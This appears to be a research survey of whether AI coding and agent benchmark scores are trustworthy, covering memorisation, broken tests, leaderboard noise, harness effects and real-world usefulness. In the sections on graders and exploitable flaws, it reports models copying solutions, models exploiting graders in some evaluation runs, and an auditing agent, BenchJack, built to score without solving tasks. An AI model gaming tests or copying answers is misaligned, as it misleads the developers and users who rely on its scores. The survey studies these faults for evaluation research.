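To check for memorised answers more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given each task's description, fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details without revealing them. A second model rated how much new information each answer contained, and another checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer.

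GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced fixes or wording from some tasks. Claude quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the changed code. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered, so its results show that contamination occurred, but not how many points it added to the scores.

In an earlier study, *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) measured memorisation across several sets of tasks. They gave ten models the text of an issue and the project's name, but no code or file list, and asked which file needed changing. In a second test, they deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked eight of the models to write them. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in each model's code also appeared in the maintainers' version.

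| Source of the issues | o3 names a correct file | Same, when the issue gives no file path | Overlap between Claude 4 Opus's code and the real fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |

o3's accuracy at naming the right file was 17 points lower on newer issues from the same projects than on SWE-bench Verified. This drop is better evidence of memorisation than naming the right file is, since an experienced Django programmer could often do that too. Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember both particular tasks and the dozen projects as a whole. The evidence that they remember particular tasks is stronger, because o3's accuracy was only another 4 points lower on projects outside SWE-bench, which could be chance.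 Memory may not explain all of the 17-point drop either, since a model that learned an older version of the code may find the newer issues harder to locate.

Liang and colleagues also showed eight models only the lines just before each fault in SWE-bench Verified and asked them to continue the code. Depending on the model, they reproduced at least one passage of the fix exactly in 12% to 32% of tasks. The share rose with each generation of Claude, from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. But the researchers did not repeat this test on unfamiliar tasks, so some of the rise could be because more capable models are better at predicting short, obvious pieces of code.

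None of these tests measures how much memorisation raises an agent's score. An agent with access to the project can search for the faulty file, so knowing the file's name in advance may save steps without changing the result. A model has the same memorised answers in every harness, so memorisation is a poor explanation for one harness beating another with the same model. It can still distort comparisons between models or between years.

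### OpenAI's second audit

After giving up SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro. Questioning models in the same way had revealed fewer and milder signs of memorisation on that benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that pass rates on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI investigators reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same tasks and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

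The flaws can lower scores when tests require unstated details, or when descriptions leave out requirements or mislead the model. They can also raise scores when tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers judged this last flaw to be the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

A score of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Even if it passed all 69 or so that were broken mainly by weak tests, at least 36 of its passes were on tasks with hidden requirements or misleading descriptions. By the other review's counts, that minimum is 26. Some of these tasks can therefore be passed despite their faults. The model may have inferred the missing details from nearby code, remembered them, or found them somewhere it was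 not supposed to look.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied existing solutions instead of solving the tasks.

### Graders that accept wrong answers

OpenAI's first audit concentrated on tasks that models failed, whereas Yu, Cao and colleagues rechecked passing solutions in *SWE-ABS*. They wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 agents. The stricter tests rejected 2,184, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

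The true share of wrong patches could be lower, because stricter tests can also reject correct patches. But some tests clearly miss faults. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics* describes a Django patch that stops a default sort order from affecting how a database query groups its results, as the issue asks. The patch also breaks queries with an explicit sort order, but it passes because the tests cover only the default.

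The earlier experiments left open whether a harness that makes the model run many tests and choose among several patches improves more at passing tests than at fixing faults. If it does, its lead should shrink more than other harnesses' leads under the stricter tests. Comparing the same model in several harnesses under both the original and the stricter tests would show whether this happens.

Faulty grading is common outside software repair too. Of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had tasks with shortcuts or impossible demands, and seven had graders that could misjudge the result. They measured the effect on several of them:

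| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench, airline tasks | Counts doing nothing as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing gets 38% |
| WebArena | Accepts some answers that are wrong or padded with irrelevant text | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics chips | Tries too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
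| OSWorld, browser tasks | Looks for page elements that websites have since changed | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

*TAU-bench* includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. For these tasks, the grader checks that the database has stayed the same, so an agent that returns an empty reply passes. Such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, beating one running on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. It scored 6% on the retail tasks.

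Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would also be wrong, because a good agent earns many of those points by reading the rules and refusing correctly. The fault makes low scores almost meaningless, since an agent at 35% may understand less than its score suggests. It matters less for an agent that also completes most of the requests that can be fulfilled.

*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post about the same study, describes a WebArena task that asks how long a route takes. The right answer was 63 minutes, but the grader accepted "45 + 8 minutes". The grader for such answers is a language model, and Zhu and colleagues point out that WebArena's creators had not checked its accuracy. An error of up to 5 points on WebArena could change which of two agents with close scores ranks higher, but it is too small to explain STeP's lead of more than 10 points.

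Expert review does not reliably catch these faults. ScienceAgentBench's creators and nine specialists checked its 102 data-analysis tasks in several rounds. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare each task's instructions, reference solution and grader, and found 12 defects that the creators then confirmed. In one task, the instructions asked for drugs in a chemical notation but the grader looked for their ordinary names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail, and an agent tuned on the task would learn to ignore them.

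### Gaps smaller than the errors

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that by September 2026, the two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified had each solved 396 tasks, and six others were within 14 tasks of them. With differences this small, the order of the top entries may not be meaningful.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified task by task. Their scores spanned 3.6 points, and adjacent agents were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, which is one or two tasks. None of the 45 pairs differed by more than chance could explain, and the same was true of the top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The method would usually have detected a difference of about 6.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, so it could miss real differences of two or three points.

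They then used the stricter tests from *SWE-ABS* to see how much faulty grading adds to this uncertainty. For the median agent among the top 30, these tests rejected 17.7% of the patches that had previously passed. This share varied between agents by about 2 percentage points more than chance explains, which is several times the usual score gap between agents ranked next to each other.

Correcting the results reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs in the top 30 that had not been exactly tied. About as many pairs changed places when Dong and colleagues deleted the same share of passes at random. The original order of neighbours had carried almost no information, so any change of that size would have reshuffled them. This makes the leading agent's fall to fifth place under the stricter tests less striking.

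Better tests helped to separate larger groups of agents. After the correction, the number of top-30 agents statistically tied with the leader fell from 23 to five.

Tests that wrongly reject patches, including tests with unstated demands, are harder to study because nobody has published these errors for each agent. Dong and colleagues simulated them instead. When every agent had the same rate of wrongful failures, from 5% to 25%, correcting the errors never made agents next to each other on the leaderboard distinguishable. When the rates differed by agent, correcting them separated a neighbouring pair in at most 9% of simulations. Unfair tests can therefore lower scores across a whole leaderboard, while correcting them does little to show which agent is best. This would not hold if one model had memorised many more of the unstated demands than its rivals.

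A builder can therefore climb several places by fitting a harness to one or two tasks, and nobody could tell from the results whether the agent had improved. Larger differences are more robust. In September 2024, the top ten spanned 19.2 points and fell into three groups, and errors of this size could not have produced that range on their own.

Agents that pass equally often can still differ greatly in how well they do the work. In 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, the grader measures a quantity, such as running time, but records only whether it beats a threshold. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of these tasks with four models and kept the measurements. Three of the models tied on passes. On a task that asks for faster financial calculations, all three passed every time, but Claude Opus 5's typical solution was 10.9 times as fast as the starting code, while the other two models' were 1.3 times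 as fast. Three attempts per task are too few to rank the models overall.

### Flaws that agents could exploit

Wang, Li and their colleagues built BenchJack, an automatic auditor based on a coding agent, to find out how many benchmarks allow grader exploits. It studies a benchmark's code, lists the weaknesses, and then tries to get the highest score without solving any task. It must use the official grading procedure and only the information and actions available to an agent during an ordinary run.

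BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld. It reached a nearly perfect score on nine of the ten. The number of flaws is a poor guide to how reliable a benchmark's score is. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task is enough to make the whole score unreliable.

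The researchers also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The first repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. After up to three rounds of repair, that share was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to basic design choices, such as poor separation between the agent's workspace and the grader, which small repairs cannot fix.

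These results show what an agent could do if it set out to cheat, but not whether the top-ranked agents did cheat. BenchJack was told to look for weaknesses, while ordinary agents are told to fix a bug or book a flight, and most may never try anything else.

Some agents have raised their scores by copying answers or exploiting graders. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose developers announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied about a quarter of its correct answers, and without them it would have scored about 61%. They also cite METR's observation that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited graders in more than 30% of evaluation runs. By contrast, when Dong and colleagues reran Terminal-Bench tasks, only 2 of 156 runs passed by using an exploit, both by the same model. They had also left out three leaderboard submissions flagged for cheating.

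The rates range from about 1% to over 30% depending on the model, the instructions and the benchmark, so they cannot be averaged into a general correction for agent scores. Finding out how much a particular agent gained requires reading the logs of its runs, which is possible only if its developers release them.

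## Whether scores predict other benchmarks and real work

Another way to judge a score is to check whether it predicts how well agents do on other tests and how useful they are at work. The more a score reflects fitting to one test rather than general capability, the less it should predict either.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

The strongest evidence that benchmark scores indicate something about general capability comes from comparing many models on many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models rank higher if they do well on harder benchmarks, and Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks.

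Benchmarks mostly agree on which models are better, as they must for a single scale to make much sense. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 agree on which of two models is better about 77% of the time. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

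Some of this agreement arises only because models improve over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so scores on two benchmarks will correlate across many years of models even if the benchmarks rank this year's models differently. Among models of similar strength, agreement can be much weaker. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) compared six models that scored between 86 and 88 on the MMLU exam and found that their scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by as much as 30 points.

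Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* asks how much a single scale leaves out. The method, principal component analysis, gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores. It chooses the weights so that this sum, called the first component, accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. It then looks for another sum, unrelated to the first, that accounts for as much as possible of what remains. If k benchmarks all correlate with each other at the same level r, the first component's share of the variation is

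(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

For 20 benchmarks, that is 5% if they have nothing in common and 52.5% if r is 0.5.

In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounted for about half of the variation. All its weights were positive and fairly similar. SWE-bench Verified, for example, had a weight of 0.23, compared with 0.30 for a set of difficult science questions. A model that does well on one of these benchmarks therefore tends to do well on the others.

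The next component was barely larger than expected from random data. It was high for models that did well at office tasks and operating a computer but badly at understanding video and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Many benchmark scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may make the data look more uniform than they are.

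Benchmark scores could share a common factor for two reasons. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with every task, or developers may work separately on each skill that customers want, so that all the scores rise together even though improving one skill doesn't improve another. Epoch AI says the data look much the same in both cases. It regards Claudiness as slight evidence for separate work, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

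These analyses are less informative about tailored agents, because they compare models, not harnesses. For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI keeps only the best score across the model's reasoning settings, and many of the benchmarks need no harness. A general factor for models could not have predicted STeP's lead on WebArena, for example, because most of that lead came from the harness. Correlations also can't reveal inflation that raises every score equally, because it leaves the models in the same order.

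### Rankings and scores when the harness changes

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, does include the harness, with data on 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Ndzomga aimed to save money by running new agents on only some of a benchmark's tasks, typically less than half, and predicting the full results from those. The paper reports how well this predicted the agents' ranking and their scores, using R² for the scores. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average score for every agent, and negative for worse predictions.

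With the best selection method for each benchmark, predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 and an R² of 0.90 when the data already included other agents with the same harness. When the new agent's harness was absent from the data, the rank correlation fell only slightly, to 0.92, but R² fell to 0.65. On Online-Mind2Web, R² fell below zero, although the predicted order was still nearly right. Averaged over all the selection methods, the rank correlation for an unseen harness was 0.87 and R² was 0.50.

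The ranking of agents can stay the same when their scores change, because raising or lowering all scores by a similar amount does not reorder them. Ndzomga concludes that agent benchmarks are better at ranking agents than at measuring what they can do. But Ndzomga predicts a benchmark's result from part of the same benchmark, so the study cannot detect tailoring. An agent with a lookup table for all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks would get full marks on any selection of them, and the method would correctly predict that it ranks first. The study also had limited harness variety, since seven of the eight benchmarks had only two harnesses each.

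*Agent Evaluation Reliability* distinguishes between ranking agents and ranking the models inside them. It defines the reliability of a model ranking as the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between models:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model, task)/t + V(model, harness)/h + V(rest)/(t × h)].

V stands for variance, t for the number of tasks and h for the number of harnesses. V(model, task) measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, and V(model, harness) measures how much they differ in which harnesses suit them. Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by t but does not change V(model, harness)/h.

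On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete agents but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models. Adding more similar tasks, however many, would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10, because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses. This explains how Ndzomga's rankings could be stable while differences like the 28 points Starace found for one model cast doubt on model rankings. A leaderboard can rank agents reliably on its tasks without showing which agent has the better model.

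The same study tested how well the leaderboard predicts results on four other benchmarks. The researchers used two measures for each model, its plain average score and an estimate of the part of its performance that held across benchmarks and harnesses. The plain average put about 73% of pairs of models in the right order, and the estimate about 89%.

One would expect this result if advantages tied to one harness or benchmark do not carry over. However, the plain average may also do badly because different models had run on different benchmarks and harnesses. Three of the four comparisons covered only six or seven models, and two of the outside benchmarks are closely related to ones on the leaderboard. The result supports using many benchmarks and harnesses to judge a model, but it doesn't measure how much any one harness inflates a score.

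Small tests are especially unreliable for ranking models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a trial of three models on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied with one Claude model in one harness, tied with another in a second, and came last in a third. But when the researchers reran one combination of model and harness without changing anything, its score rose by two tasks, which was enough on its own to change the ranking.

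### Close on one test, far apart on another

Public scores include some striking failures of prediction. Xia and colleagues list results for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and for DeepSWE v1.1, a set of programming tasks. Each benchmark has one lightweight harness that all the models below used:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 12.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 77.5% | 63.4% |
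| Muse Spark 1.1 | 77.9% | 53.0% |

The scores differed by about four points on the first benchmark and by 41 to 51 points on the second. Anyone who used Gemini's Terminal-Bench score to estimate how well it does longer programming work would have been badly wrong.

The models' order was much easier to predict than their scores. Gemini came last on both benchmarks, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.81 across the 13 models that Xia and colleagues list with these two harnesses. Ndzomga found the same pattern within single benchmarks.

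Differences in how the harnesses were tailored cannot explain Gemini's low score, since the other models used the same harnesses. Gemini may have had more training on terminal tasks than on this kind of programming, or it may have worked badly with the DeepSWE harness, as o3 did with the generalist harness described earlier. The public scores also come from different testers, who may have used different settings. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to run Gemini on DeepSWE in several harnesses.

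### Patches that pass and patches that people would merge

A benchmark score predicts results on another automatic test more easily than it predicts usefulness, because both tests can miss the same flaws. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), people who maintain the software judged the agents' pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. Merging a PR into "main" makes it part of the official version.

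METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks, and decided whether to accept each one or ask for changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. It showed them only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and counted the rest as rejected.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had once accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

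After this adjustment, merge rates were still 24.2 points below the benchmark scores on average (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests on a little under 60% of tasks and had an adjusted merge rate of about a third. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, but changing it by one standard error would change the adjusted gap by only three or four points.

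Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and some because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. METR assumed that maintainers would also have rejected nearly all the patches that failed the tests, and a check of 31 such patches supported this. But OpenAI found many unfair tests among the benchmark's harder tasks, so the true merge rates may be somewhat higher.

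The study also raises doubts about rankings. METR estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to 50%. When success meant passing the benchmark's tests, the estimate for GPT-5 was 39 minutes, second only to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50. When success meant that maintainers would merge the code, the estimate for GPT-5 fell to 2 minutes, no better than the oldest model in the study, and Sonnet's fell to 8. These estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so the large difference between the two sets of results matters more than the exact minutes. METR found only weak evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than scores.

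Tailoring the harness to the benchmark is probably not the main cause of the gap between scores and merge rates. The patches came from Epoch AI's harness, which tended to score lower than the model developers' own harnesses and so was plausibly less tailored to the benchmark. METR guesses that a better harness would raise scores and merge rates about equally, but did not test this. If a harness is tuned only on test results, nothing in the tuning rewards better style, so the gap could widen.

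Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models lacked the ability to satisfy maintainers, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. An agent tailored to a project's own standards might do much better, and this would benefit its users.

### Benchmarks built to resemble real work

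Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to make maintainers' standards part of the benchmark. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* describes how more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Grading covers correctness, the quality of the agent's own tests, style, and whether a change does more than it should. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a harder version from October 2026. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those of version 1.1.

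The best score at launch was 45.5%, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. A change that fails an essential requirement gets zero, and any other change gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets, so a score of 49.1% does not mean that a maintainer would merge 49.1% of the model's changes.

Cognition also lists six models' scores on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
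|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The models' scores were within eight points of each other on the older version and spread across 22 points on the newer one. Five models kept their relative order, while SWE-2 fell from third to last. SWE-2 may have been trained to suit the older tasks, or it may be worse than the other models at making large changes. Either could explain its fall, and the scores don't show which.

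*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests complete agent products instead of bare models on 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their main business. The tasks keep the vague requirements and mixed file types of the original requests. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100, while the same model scored 53.45 in Codex. Scores also varied by field, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources.

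Lu and colleagues see the best score as a sign of a large gap between research benchmarks and real use. The score alone cannot establish that, because 64 points on their scale is not comparable with, say, 80% of SWE-bench tasks passed. The differences between products and between fields are more informative, because they mean that a company cannot predict its results from a model's score, or even from the same product's results in another field.

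The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring whether a customer would pay for an AI's work. It has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

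The best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) reports. That is an increase from 6 projects to about 39. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* also gives rates for two other models, which can be set beside the programming scores that Xia and colleagues list:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE v1.1 | Remote Labor Index |
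|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.6% | 70.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.6% | 59.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 67.0% | 6.3% |

Models with similar scores on a respected agent benchmark can still differ in how useful they are elsewhere. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score almost the same on Terminal-Bench, but Fable 5 completed about twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8 and more than two and a half times as many as GPT-5.5. Its lead is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference between the other two could easily be. Fable 5 may have done better partly because much freelance work involves design and video, which a command-line test does not cover, or because the models used harnesses of different quality.

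The index also supports the case for general progress, because its work is far more varied than software repair, people grade it, and the best rate rose more than sixfold in nine months. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this index and two similar benchmarks to go along with real economic usefulness. But they say even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions, since the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained.

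### What happened to programmers' output

Workplace data avoid the artificial conditions of a benchmark, and they have sometimes conflicted sharply with benchmark scores. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although leading models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Models and the ways people use them have changed a great deal since then.

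*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. If the agents had mostly produced code that passed tests but broke things in use, that share should have risen.

The result is a limited measure of value. Developers told to double their output have a reason to split work into smaller pull requests, and a company may keep mediocre code instead of reverting it. METR's maintainers rejected many patches for poor style, a flaw that would rarely lead anyone to revert a change later.

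Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

The two studies are compatible because AI can greatly speed up coding while people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare a release. A 30% rise in releases would still be substantial, and hard to explain if agents had only become better at passing benchmarks. But a doubling of pull requests, or of a benchmark score, would mean much less than a doubling of useful software.

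Neither study can show how well scores predict usefulness, because neither compares agents with different scores. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning different agents to similar teams and checking whether the teams with higher-scoring agents released more working software. The test would be most informative if some of the agents used the same model in different harnesses, because the model could not then explain any difference in results between those agents.

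### Problems nobody could tune for

Some of the strongest evidence of AI progress comes from problems outside benchmarks whose answers nobody knew. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that anyone can check the counterexample quickly, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

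A model could not have memorised these answers from its training data or been given them by a developer through its harness. Mathematicians can also check the results independently, so the successes do not depend on a weak grader. These successes refute the claim that AI progress is an illusion created by tuning systems to tests.

Helping to solve an open problem in one field does not show that a model's skill carries over to every other field. Developers cannot tune a model for an unknown proof, but they can train it intensively on mathematics. Epoch AI had found that earlier Claude models were relatively weak at the hardest mathematics problems. A later Claude model helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture. That success could reflect a general improvement, deliberate work on mathematics, or both.

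The proofs also don't show whether a particular agent's score is inflated. Suppose a web agent's score rises from 40% to 70% in a year, with 20 points coming from a better model and 10 from rules about the benchmark's websites. The model has improved, but the score overstates how well the agent would do on other sites. An AI proof of a famous conjecture makes the 20 points more believable but is no evidence about the other 10. Measuring those 10 points requires running the agent on websites its builders have not seen.

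## What changes in leaderboard rules have shown

Leaderboard organisers decide how much help an agent may use. When they change the rules, the same model often has scores under both the old and new rules, and the difference shows how much the extra help raised the score. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 under very strict rules and loosened them in September, so its results allow several such comparisons.

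### From no harness to two

*ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds of overfitting that the foundation wanted to keep off its official leaderboard. In task-specific overfitting, someone who has seen the public games trains a model or builds a harness, then reports its score on those same games. In domain-specific overfitting, someone prepares an agent for this type of game in general, for example by training it on many imitations or choosing the tools that best suit such games.

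The foundation therefore took official scores only from private games, and tested models only through the general-purpose services that companies offer. It gave every model the same short prompt, telling it that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The models had no tools. ARC Prize called this testing without a harness, although some software still had to show the model each screen and control what it could remember. Builders could submit their own harnesses to a separate community leaderboard, where they reported their own scores.

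No model reached 1% under these rules, and with scores this close to zero, their order meant very little. The paper ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first, at 0.50%, but The Decoder's launch report, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ranks it third, at 0.25%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4.

ARC Prize at first looked for the causes in the models. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists three common failures. The models saw what an action did but did not work out the general rule, mistook one game for another, or finished a level without learning how the game worked.

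In July, OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found another cause. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarize long histories, a step called compaction. With both of these settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

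OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large effect itself when it compared GPT-6 Astra's scores with the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The foundation has reported results from both since September. The adapter's higher scores did not come from spending more on computation. Astra's best run with the adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for its best run in the Standard harness. On the games that both harnesses solved at the same reasoning setting, ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

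Other teams ran Sol in more elaborate harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness made for these games. In Schema, the model writes each game's rules as a program and tests them against what happens in the game.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Private | 7.8% |
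| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Rodionov's general agent | Public | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | Public | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Private | 98.6% |

Both Astra scores are for the maximum reasoning setting. On the public games, Schema scored 82 points more than the official harness. Rodionov's agent, which used the same code, prompts and tools on Terminal-Bench, scored 76 points more than the official harness. Most of what the official rules excluded was therefore general equipment, such as a memory and the ability to run code, and only a small part was specific to the games. The figures are rough because different teams produced them, and because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to rerun every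 game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

An advantage of the strict rules was that they fixed the harness, so nobody could raise a score by writing a better one. Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score on the private games was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September. Harness tailoring cannot explain that rise, so the rise is strong evidence that the models themselves improved, though training on similar games may account for some of it.

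ARC Prize's contest has a third set of rules. Builders may design any harness they like, but they cannot see the test games, and their agents must run offline. ARC Prize announced in December that Tufa Labs had won with 72.56%. In June, ARC Prize said, the team's agent was running on Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model. An agent built for this contest can therefore do well on games its builders have never seen, which counts against ARC Prize's early conclusion that such harnesses work only on familiar games. The result does not show how well the agent would do at anything other than games.

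### The dispute over Symbolica's agent

On the day ARC-AGI-3 launched, the company Symbolica announced a score of 36.08%. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the company's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, finished 7 of the 25 public games and 113 of 182 levels. Scores on single games ranged from 0.22% to 97.6%. The run cost $1,005. Symbolica gave Opus 4.6's score without the agent as 0.25%, at a cost of $8,900.

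That 0.25% matches the official score reported at launch, and official scores come only from private games. The two scores Symbolica compared therefore almost certainly came from different games as well as different harnesses. The company did label its own score unverified.

The argument that followed was mostly about the word "general". In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News discussion, the user lairv relayed the builders' statement that the harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. A user called cxdorn, who had worked on early versions of Symbolica's software but not on this agent, defended it, saying that the underlying framework, Agentica, can connect a model to the functions of any program. cxdorn argued that the functions for playing these games are naturally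 specific to them, and that any harness has to explain to the model how to use its tools. In cxdorn's view, the agent was a fair test of how well a model plays when it gets simple, efficient controls but no solutions.

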